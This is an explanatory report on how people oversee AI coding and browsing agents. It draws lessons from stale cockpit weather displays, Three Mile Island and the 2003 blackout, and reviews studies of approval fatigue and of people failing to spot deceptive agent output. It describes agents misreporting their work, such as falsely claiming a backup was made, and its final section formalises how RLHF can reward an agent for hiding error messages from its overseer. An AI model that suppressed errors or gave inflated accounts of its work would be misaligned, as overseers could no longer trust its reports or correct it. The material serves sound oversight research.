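Reading an agent's internal state cannot reveal a change that never reached the agent. Fayyazi and colleagues prove this for their paired tasks. Until the deciding fact appears, the agent receives the same input in both versions, and its internal state depends only on that input and the model's parameters. Any probe therefore raises an alarm equally often in both versions, so its catch rate equals its false refusal rate. Consistent with this, the measured AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.51 for violations that came before the agent had seen the fact.

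The same limit applies to the database case. The model finished writing its request at 09:02 and did not run while the request waited, so its internal state contained no information about the service that connected at 10:10. A perfect probe at 10:30 would have found that the agent sincerely represented the database as unused. Showing the probe's reassuring score beside the prompt might have made the overseer less likely to check.

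A probe could be more useful against the false claim about a backup, but only if the agent had read an error showing that the backup failed. The probe might then detect the conflict between that error and the agent's report.

An experiment with simulated airline customers shows that giving an agent a fact it lacks can help it follow the rules. When gpt-oss broke the airline's rules, it usually had not checked them. Intervening with the probe made no real difference, as gpt-oss broke rules in 15.0% of runs with the intervention and 14.2% without it. The researchers also placed agents at 99 points where another agent had gone on to break a rule. gpt-oss continued with the violation in 40% of cases and Gemma-4 in 15%. When the researchers added a truthful answer that the action was not allowed, neither model continued in any of the 99 cases.

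## What have cockpits and control rooms shown about stale and misleading displays?

Pilots, reactor operators and power-grid controllers have supervised machines through displays for decades. After a serious accident, official investigators reconstruct what the display showed and what was true at the time. Their reports show in detail how a faulty display leads to a bad decision, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the flights and shifts on which an old or wrong display did no harm.

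### Weather pictures older than their labels

Many small aircraft carry a screen that shows rain detected by NEXRAD, a network of US ground-based weather radars. A provider combines scans from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and sends it to the cockpit, where a label shows its age. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2012), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, warned pilots in a safety alert that the label counts from when the provider creates the mosaic. The weather shown is always older than the label indicates, in extreme cases by 15 to 20 minutes. A new mosaic may not contain a new scan from every radar.

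The alert followed two fatal crashes. On 19 December 2011, a small plane broke up in a rain shower near Bryan, Texas, killing the pilot and four passengers. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* uses the provider's data to reconstruct the last weather picture available to the pilot. The picture was 8 minutes and 22 seconds old, but its label probably gave its age as one minute. It would have shown the line of showers a mile east of the flight path while the plane was inside a very strong shower.

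Storms to the west were moving at 45 knots. At that speed, a storm travels three quarters of a nautical mile in one minute and more than six in 8 minutes and 22 seconds. A pilot who allowed for the age on the label would still have misplaced such a storm by about five and a half nautical miles. This shower was also growing as it moved, so the pilot could not have worked out its current strength even from the correct age.

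The pilot had been steering south to find a gap in the rain. At 21:42, an air traffic controller warned him that he was heading into heavy weather and suggested a turn. The pilot replied that he was already in it. The NTSB named his reliance on outdated weather information as a contributing cause. The manual for his type of unit warned in general terms that the radar data was not real-time and was for "long-range planning purposes only", but the label gave a precise and reassuring number.

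The other crash is weaker evidence against the display. In March 2010, a medical helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, killing the pilot and two nurses. About halfway through the flight, the pilot received a weather picture labelled one minute old that showed the severe weather seven miles from the home base. According to the NTSB, the picture was about five minutes old and the storm was already reaching the base. However, the pilot had decided to fly before he received the picture, and the investigators blamed that decision. The NTSB text reproduced in accidents.app's *Brownsville, TN, USA* says that he knew about the storm and thought he had about 18 minutes to beat it. A colleague at the base had looked at a radar picture and estimated that the front was moving at 25 miles per hour, but it was moving at about 70. An accurate picture during the flight might still have persuaded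 the pilot to turn back.

### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

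The light correctly showed that the signal had been sent, but it didn't show the valve's position, so operators could not tell from it that the valve had stuck open again. The President's Commission found that the plant had added the light after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier.

Because the operators believed the valve was closed, they disregarded other signs of a leak. They worried that the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, was filling with water, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

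The light explains only part of the accident. The Commission also criticised the operators' training and the emergency procedures. More than 100 alarms sounded early on, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were hard to find because they were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed alarms fell more than an hour behind, so its printout was out of date.

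### Alarms that stopped without anyone knowing

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid. FirstEnergy's operators couldn't watch every line and voltage at once, so they relied on software to sound an alarm when equipment changed state or passed a safe limit, but that software stalled that afternoon.

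| Time | Live state | What the control room saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | No further alarms appear |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility reports it, and an operator dismisses the report |
| 14:54 | Both servers running the alarm software are down | Charts keep scrolling but repeat the last valid reading |
| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and fails | No alarm |
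| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay dead | The computer staff believe they have fixed the problem and don't check with the operators |
| 15:32 | A third major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The line that disconnected at 14:27 fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | The alarms are still dead | An operator tells the computer staff about them |

The operators' display was partial because it omitted the line failures. It was also stale in places, since the frozen charts kept scrolling as if they were recording new data. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. While the servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh.

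According to the Task Force's timeline, 88 minutes passed between the stall and the operator's call to the computer staff. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body for grid reliability, says that operators took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting the alarms. It adds that if they had known, they could have warned neighbouring systems to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely. But overgrown trees, not the alarms, caused the lines to fail, and the Task Force lists poor tree trimming as a separate cause of the blackout.

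The operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong, which was reasonable as long as the software worked. Suppose a serious fault occurs in 5% of hours and working software always detects it. If there is a 1% chance that the software has failed, the chance of an undetected fault in an hour without alarms is only about 0.05%. If the software has definitely failed, the chance is 5%, but the operators can't tell the difference because they hear no alarms in either case.

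Calls from outside the control room could have shown FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms were not working properly. One correct report of a line failure that had produced no alarm would have been enough. A neighbouring utility called about the 14:27 event, but the operator who took the call trusted his own tools and didn't follow up. Operators also received calls from a nuclear plant, another FirstEnergy control centre and two regional coordinators.

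Alarms at MISO, one of those coordinators, did register equipment trips on FirstEnergy's system that FirstEnergy's own alarms no longer showed, but MISO's staff missed them. The alarms were hard to use because each named a circuit breaker, and staff had to look up which line it belonged to since they couldn't click on the alarm for details.

### Why capable operators were misled

The Task Force blamed "inadequate situational awareness" for much of what happened in FirstEnergy's control room. The standard account of situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley gave in 1995, has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice the line failures at first, and they didn't understand what callers' reports of possible failures meant. At Three Mile Island, the operators noticed the light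 but misunderstood it. The helicopter pilot's colleague saw the storm and understood its danger but badly misjudged how soon it would arrive.

A fuller display most directly helps people notice things. Understanding the light at Three Mile Island required knowing what it measured, and anticipating the storm required knowing its speed.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why long experience with a reliable machine may not help people supervise it. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. That person gets little practice at the task and has little reason to watch closely while everything goes well. An alarm can draw attention to a fault, but Bainbridge points out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. She also doubts the traditional remedy of making operators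 keep a log, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

Her argument applies even when the display is accurate. If a machine uses more information than a person can follow, or works faster than a person can, the person can't check each decision and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An overseer who approves the last of an agent's 59 actions is in much the same position.

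### Few experiments on delayed displays

An accident report can't fully separate the effect of an outdated display from the effects of tiredness, bad weather or a wish to get home. An experiment could, by giving people the same display with different delays and comparing their decisions. Few such experiments seem to exist on decisions like the Texas pilot's. *The Effect of Time Display Format on Cognitive Performance*, a 2024 study of cockpit radar, cites earlier research showing that pilots tend to overlook the delay or underestimate its effect. It adds that few studies have examined how to display the time and that no common standard exists.

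In one experiment, 21 participants compared two radar images, using the time labels to judge how old the images were and which was newer. Some labels gave the age directly, while others gave a clock time or Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many aviation weather products use. Participants were fastest and most accurate with the direct age, whether the delay was short, medium or long. When the label used UTC and the delay was long, they were slowest and their accuracy was low. This is probably because working out an age from a clock time takes a subtraction, and UTC may also need a time-zone conversion.

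The experiment shows that a direct age is easier to read, but it didn't test whether reading one leads people to make safer decisions. A better format also doesn't help when the age itself is wrong, as it was in Texas.

Research on remote control is more encouraging. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people who operated a mechanical hand with a delay between each movement and its appearance on the display. The operators learned to make a small movement, wait for its result and then make the next. The delay slowed them down, but they could work around it because they knew about it and could correct a small mistake. An overseer usually can't handle the deletion of a database this way, by deleting a small part and waiting to see whether it causes problems.

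Knowing in general that data arrives late doesn't seem to be enough either. An Aviation Week article suggests that practically every pilot knows cockpit radar pictures are delayed, yet it reports 13 accidents in the NTSB's database in which the analysis mentioned NEXRAD weather radar. In a separate report on the accident of a pilot who continued into an area of known thunderstorms, the NTSB listed his reliance on such radar data and his inexperience as contributing factors. The 13 accidents don't show how risky the pictures are without a count of safe flights for comparison.

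### Lessons for approval prompts

The error in the weather label is easy to repeat in an approval prompt. Suppose an agent checks for writes at 09:00, relies on a list of backups from the previous night and creates its request at 09:02. If the prompt is labelled "as of 09:02", the label shows when the request was created, but the list of backups is many hours older. A single label should show the age of the oldest reading that matters to the decision. That age also has to keep updating, because a fixed "2 minutes old" would still be on the screen at 10:30.

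Software can also make a command look like a completed action, as the light at Three Mile Island did. A storage service may reply that it has accepted a backup request before it has copied any data. If the agent then reports a finished backup, the log of tool calls may not reveal the mistake, because it contains only the request and the reply.

The 2003 blackout showed that a lack of warnings doesn't always mean nothing is wrong. When an approval prompt shows no warning about connected services, the harness may have checked for them and found none, or the check may have failed to run. A line such as "Connected services: none found at 09:00" would show the overseer which of these happened. But even a completed check may not have worked. When FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the server, the diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, yet the alarm software still produced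 no alarms.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An overseer has an advantage over the people in these accidents because the overseer can wait. A reactor keeps producing heat and a plane has to keep flying while people work out what is wrong, but a harness can hold a deletion indefinitely, and refusing it leaves the database as it was. People don't always take the safe option, though. The helicopter pilot could have stayed at the hospital, but he was near the end of a 12-hour shift and wanted to bring the helicopter home. A user who wants an agent to finish a task may feel a milder form of the same pressure.

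The pilots were also licensed and the control-room staff ran their systems for a living, while many people who approve an agent's actions have never learned what its commands do. These people are probably no better at spotting a faulty display. But the accidents don't prove that training is useless, since the President's Commission found the training at Three Mile Island deficient. Approving one action without time pressure may also be much easier than diagnosing a reactor fault while 100 alarms sound. Experiments with agents are needed to settle how well ordinary users do.

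Physical systems also give a careful operator more ways to compensate for a stale or false display than an AI approval prompt does. A storm has to cross the space between two places, so a pilot who knows its speed and the true age of the picture can estimate where it is now. An overseer with an outdated view of a computer system can't infer in the same way that a new service has been connected. Physical readings also constrain one another. A leak affects pressure, temperature and water level, so a false indication that a valve has closed will often conflict with another instrument. An AI's false claim that it has made a backup may conflict with nothing else on the approval prompt.

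The biggest difference from these accidents is that an AI agent writes the display itself. It chooses what to check and then describes its own proposal, and its training may have favoured descriptions that people approve. The radar label and the valve light were wrong for fixed technical reasons, unrelated to what the pilot or operator would decide. Sources outside the agent are therefore more important than outside sources were in the accidents, where the air traffic controller, the other reactor instruments and the neighbouring utility all provided evidence that did not depend on the faulty display.

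It also makes the fault harder to repair. Engineers can correct an indicator like the one at Three Mile Island by connecting it to a sensor on the valve, and operators can then learn what the light means. An agent writes a new description for each request, so fifty accurate descriptions don't guarantee that the next one will be accurate.

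## How often do people notice that something is wrong?

Experiments can measure how often people catch a fault on a display by planting one and counting the people who notice. Accident reports don't show this rate. The meaning of the count depends on whether careful reading would have revealed the fault.

### A dangerous command in plain view

The largest experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested the simplest case. In this coding study, 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid by a research vendor, answered approval prompts as they worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

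Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous.

The screen almost always showed enough to identify the dangerous command, since a harmless request would rarely look like a clearly dangerous one, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the testers themselves. The value of their review also depends on how often they refused harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, then at the earlier stakes (1% of proposals harmful, a loss of 50 and a benefit of 1) their review would add about 0.04 per proposal, compared with 0.5 for an overseer who made no mistakes. At the 5% catch rate,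 review would do slightly more harm than good, because the benefit lost by refusing harmless actions would exceed the harm prevented.

The decline over a session fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering many of them, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Anthropic doesn't say how the dangerous prompt was timed, and testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt than those who read. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect another. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the loss is 50 times the benefit of a routine action, reading every prompt perfectly prevents an average loss per prompt of only 5% of that benefit. The reader gains even less if other people bear most of the loss.

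The testers' own files were not at risk, which probably made them less careful than developers working on real projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, so the true rate for working developers could be higher or lower. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change, and its brief description of the method does not list the commands. Even if the catch rate in real work were three times as high, most people would still approve a dangerous command shown on the screen.

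### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve without reading, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because an overseer who made no mistakes would still approve 99% of proposals if 1% were harmful.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply accept whatever an agent proposes. But this rate doesn't measure the same thing as the rejection rate for commands. A user may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it. Plans also usually come before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas commands tend to interrupt them in the middle of something else.

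Users' settings are better evidence that many don't find the prompts worth answering. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. For 43% of users, the rule covered an interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses approval altogether.

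### Careful with code, quick with actions

Some people who approve commands without reading them review carefully in other parts of their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how closely they review the code an agent writes, and how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review.

Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

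This may be partly because code gives a reviewer something concrete to check. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without close review. A command's effects may not appear in a diff, and the prompt may not show them either, as with "python3 setup.py".

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more quickly. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause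 physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did.

The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the percentages don't describe developers in general. They may also be too low, because the developers described their own habits and could report only the inattention they were aware of.

### When the agent's output is false

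Reading the prompt carefully would have been enough to catch the dangerous command in the testers' experiment, but it may not be enough when someone has tampered with the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues studied this in *Are You Sure?* (2026) using HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates work with AI agents. Each of 303 participants completed three of nine scenarios in which the agent's output worked against them, such as a biased ranking of job candidates, an inflated travel price or a recommendation to install a malicious software package.

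Participants had not been told to look for deception, and the introduction encouraged them to concentrate on the task. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among those who got only a general disclaimer at the start, the rate was 8.6%. This rate seems to count scenarios rather than people, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at some point.

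A stricter measure also required participants to describe correctly what was wrong, and only 2.7% did. People need that level of understanding to repair the damage or warn colleagues. But a vague suspicion can be enough to refuse an action, so the 8.6% figure is more relevant to approval.

Participants reported what they had noticed but did not decide whether to refuse a particular action, so neither figure is a catch rate. Every scenario contained a deception, so the study can't show how often people would find something odd in an honest agent's work. Since "unsure" counted as noticing, some of the 8.6% may have been false alarms.

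The scenarios include both facts that participants missed and displays that were misleading. Participants choosing a job candidate had the applicants' CVs and could have compared them with the agent's ranking. Checking a travel price took more work, and someone who had never heard of the recommended software package would have seen nothing on the screen to show that it was malicious.

### Expertise and warnings

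HAT-Lab compared three warnings. One group saw a disclaimer at the start, another saw a reminder beside every response, and the third got an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output looked suspicious. The table shows how often participants noticed that something was wrong.

| Warning | Technical experts | Other participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
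| Reminder beside each response | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

The experts did slightly worse than the other participants on every warning, which Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and take the process behind it for granted. In the scenario with the malicious package, no expert noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did. But Li and colleagues give no significance test for the comparison, and gaps of three or four points could easily be chance in groups of this size. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

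Participants who felt more confident about recognising problems with AI were no better at noticing them. About three-quarters of participants felt confident that they could, but with the disclaimer, the more confident ones noticed 8.0% of the deceptions and the less confident ones 8.9%. People who trusted the agent less during the task noticed far more (23% against 7%), but this may be because noticing a problem lowered their trust, rather than because distrust made them more alert.

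The interrupting alert roughly tripled the rate at which people noticed something. Yet in three-quarters of cases, participants still reported nothing unusual, even though the alert had stopped them because the output looked suspicious. Its effect varied between tasks:

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
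| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A reader can see at a glance that a cover letter is poor, but has to compare itineraries to discover that a price is too high. An alert gets people to look, but they still need an easy way to find out what is wrong.

Participants who missed a deception often trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen one of the stronger warnings. One said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety", apparently taking it as proof that the system was protecting them.

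The paper reports that about 100 people saw each warning in its text, but gives 183, 60 and 60 in its tables. The ranking of the three warnings is plausible, but the exact size of the improvement is less certain.

### Attentive people with nothing to check against

People can also be fooled when they are paying attention and have a reason to get the answer right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations with the answers.

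| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full chain of thought | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 20.8 points |

The last column corresponds to c − r, the catch rate minus the false refusal rate. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't support that, because the full chain of thought produced an equally large difference. With the chain of thought, people accepted more correct answers than with no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. With the arguments for and against, they also accepted fewer wrong answers.

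In the experiment, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group without any explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest in the group with arguments on both sides, at 40.9%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the chain of thought increases false trust compared with no explanation. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so these differences could easily be chance.

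Participants' feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the AI's answer was right. When they found a chain of thought helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong. They accepted only 36% when they didn't find it helpful, and their judgements were more accurate (67% against 56%). Participants gave these ratings after judging the answers, so they may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

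These were exam problems rather than agent actions, and wrong answers were far more common than harmful requests probably are in daily use. Still, an overseer is in a similar position when an agent gives reasons for running a command the overseer doesn't understand. The overseer can judge whether the reasons sound sensible, but not whether they are true.

### Looking only where the agent looks

Watching an agent can also draw people's attention away from the rest of a page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) studied this using dark patterns, web designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on such pages themselves and oversaw an agent in eight others. To oversee the agent, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could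 let the recording continue to show approval or skip ahead to show disagreement.

Overseers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, but its table doesn't.) Much of the credit belongs to the agent. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator had avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The person's judgement therefore mattered most in those five tasks:

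| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose data | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person choosing differently would change it by about nine points. On average, people avoided the manipulation 54% of the time as overseers and 33% when working alone. Overseeing an agent seems to have helped, but overseers still let almost half of these manipulations through.

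The overseers avoided more manipulations but seemed less aware of them. They said they had not noticed one in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. They could avoid a manipulation without noticing it because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. As in HAT-Lab, a suspicion could be enough to prevent harm.

The gap in awareness is small enough to be due to chance, but the interviews suggest a cause. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One told Tang and colleagues, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices, which took their attention away from the page. The agent's path thus affected what people noticed even when the manipulation was in view. It also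 limited what they could see, since a recording shows only the pages the agent opened.

### Shortcuts at work

Experiments show how often people miss a fault, while interviews help explain what they do instead of checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked and relied on reviewing the finished code, using four shortcuts to make that review manageable.

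Some people treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One developer read the plan and ignored the steps that followed, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of time but assumes the agent followed its plan. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, more than a quarter of planned steps had no matching entry in the log.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. It also depends on whether the agent tested the right thing. In one case, the agent checked the old version and then called the new one healthy.

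The developers also often skimmed the output. One compared the agent's actions with its stated reasons and its closing summary, and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can reveal an action that contradicts the agent's reasons, but not a mistake that all three share.

Developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One said he usually has to trust the model when it uses a software library he has never used. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But two agents can agree on a mistake, as some planners and actors did in Sokoban.

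Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can inspect everything a fast agent produces. Some developers limited their use of them. One read and approved every line of serious work, and another let agents "run wild" only on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews don't establish how common the shortcuts are.

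Many developers turn to something else while an agent works. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with their own agents and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned the next task or supervised another agent, and one said, "I just watch YouTube." Park and colleagues also analysed online discussions, where developers described planning thoroughly so that they could leave an agent running, sometimes for days. If an approval prompt appears while they are away, it may be out of date by the time they answer it.

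### Inattention, missing facts and misplaced trust

The testers' experiment gives the clearest evidence of inattention, because the decisive fact was on the screen. The exam problems show misplaced trust more clearly, because the participants were paid for accuracy and usually couldn't check the answer themselves. A reliable way to check the answer could have helped them far more than urging them to concentrate. HAT-Lab and the manipulative web pages combine the two problems, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

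Overseers can't respond to a fact that is missing from their screen if they have no other source for it, so there is little need to test that case. None of these studies measured whether people notice that information is missing and ask for it, which would be more useful to know.

None of these studies varied the age of the information in an approval prompt either, so they don't show how many people would have approved the deletion at 10:30, or whether the line "last checked 90 minutes ago" would have stopped them. A direct experiment would give people the same requests with readings of different ages, with and without a label showing the age. The live state would have changed since the reading in some cases but not others. The experimenters could then see whether people refuse requests based on old readings more often when the label is present, and how many harmless requests they refuse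 as a result.

Existing results suggest that a small timestamp label would have a limited effect, since someone who approves a dangerous command in plain view is unlikely to reconsider if they see one. A prompt that interrupts the overseer and offers to refresh the live state might work better, because HAT-Lab's interrupting alert worked best when the problem was easy to check.

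## What does an AI gain when its overseer sees only part of the picture?

Overseers miss faults and accept wrong answers that look right. If a developer trains an AI on such judgements, work that only looks good can earn as much reward as work that is good. Three papers with overlapping authors analyse what an AI could gain from these mistakes, or simply from knowing things its overseer doesn't. Their results are theorems about incentives in simplified mathematical models, not observations of deployed systems. An AI "gains" from a behaviour only in the sense that the behaviour scores higher on whatever measure the mathematical model uses.

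### Training on what a person can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. A person compares many pairs of an agent's runs and picks the better run in each pair. An algorithm infers from these choices how much the person values each run, then trains the agent to produce runs with high inferred values.

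Let s be everything that happens in a run, and let the return G(s) be the run's total value to the person. A policy π gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each situation. The true value of a policy, J(π), is the average of G(s) over the runs it produces.

People don't always pick the better run. In the model, the probability that the person prefers run s to run s′ is

**1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(s) − G(s′)]))**

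Here β is a positive number that sets how reliably the person chooses the better run. Two equally good runs each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the better run's chance approaches 100% as the difference in return grows. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can infer the differences in return from the person's choices, and those differences are enough to find the best policy.

This works if the person sees the whole run. Suppose they see only O(s), which could be a log file. Several runs may leave the same log, so the person has to guess which one happened. Let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability they give to run s′ after seeing the log of run s. They then judge the log by the average return of the runs that could have produced it, weighted by these probabilities. The algorithm wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, so it credits this estimate to the run itself:

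**G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)**

The sum covers all possible runs s′. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs(s) over the runs that π produces. J measures how good the agent's runs are, and J_obs measures how good they look to someone with these beliefs.

### An error message that disappears

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding an instruction to the command. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent suppressed the error messages, because the person dislikes hidden failures.

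A successful installation leaves a message in the log whether or not the agent hides failures. If the installation fails and the agent hides it, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure and a 50% chance that the agent stopped. An open failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, which the person evaluates correctly. A hidden failure has a return of −5, but the person averages this with the return of 1 for stopping and gets −2. Hiding the error makes a failure look better (−2 instead of −4) although it is worse (−5 instead of −4).

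Suppose instead that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure a missing message means a hidden failure. The table gives the values in both cases.

| Policy | 50% success, 50% suspicion: J | J_obs | 10% success, 90% suspicion: J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
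| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA without hiding errors, but training favours hiding them unless the person is more than five-sixths sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

In the second case, the person's suspicion protects them from hidden errors but causes a different problem. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But stopping leaves the kind of log that the person distrusts, so training favours trying to install CUDA anyway, with any errors left visible.

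### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by how far the person misjudges a run. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is G_obs(s) − G(s) if that is positive, and otherwise zero. The underestimation error E⁻(s) is G(s) − G_obs(s) if that is positive, and otherwise zero. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages over the runs that a policy produces. Compared with a reference policy π_ref, a policy π shows:

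- **Deceptive inflation** if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The person overestimates it more, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification** if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The person underestimates it less, but it is worse.

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. The open attempt in the second case is overjustification. It cuts the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0, but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

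The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs is best by J_obs but not by J, and a policy π* is best by J but not by J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. A person can't overestimate and underestimate the same run, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

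**E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)**

Since π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, which we can rearrange as

**[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π\*)] + [E⁻(π\*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0**

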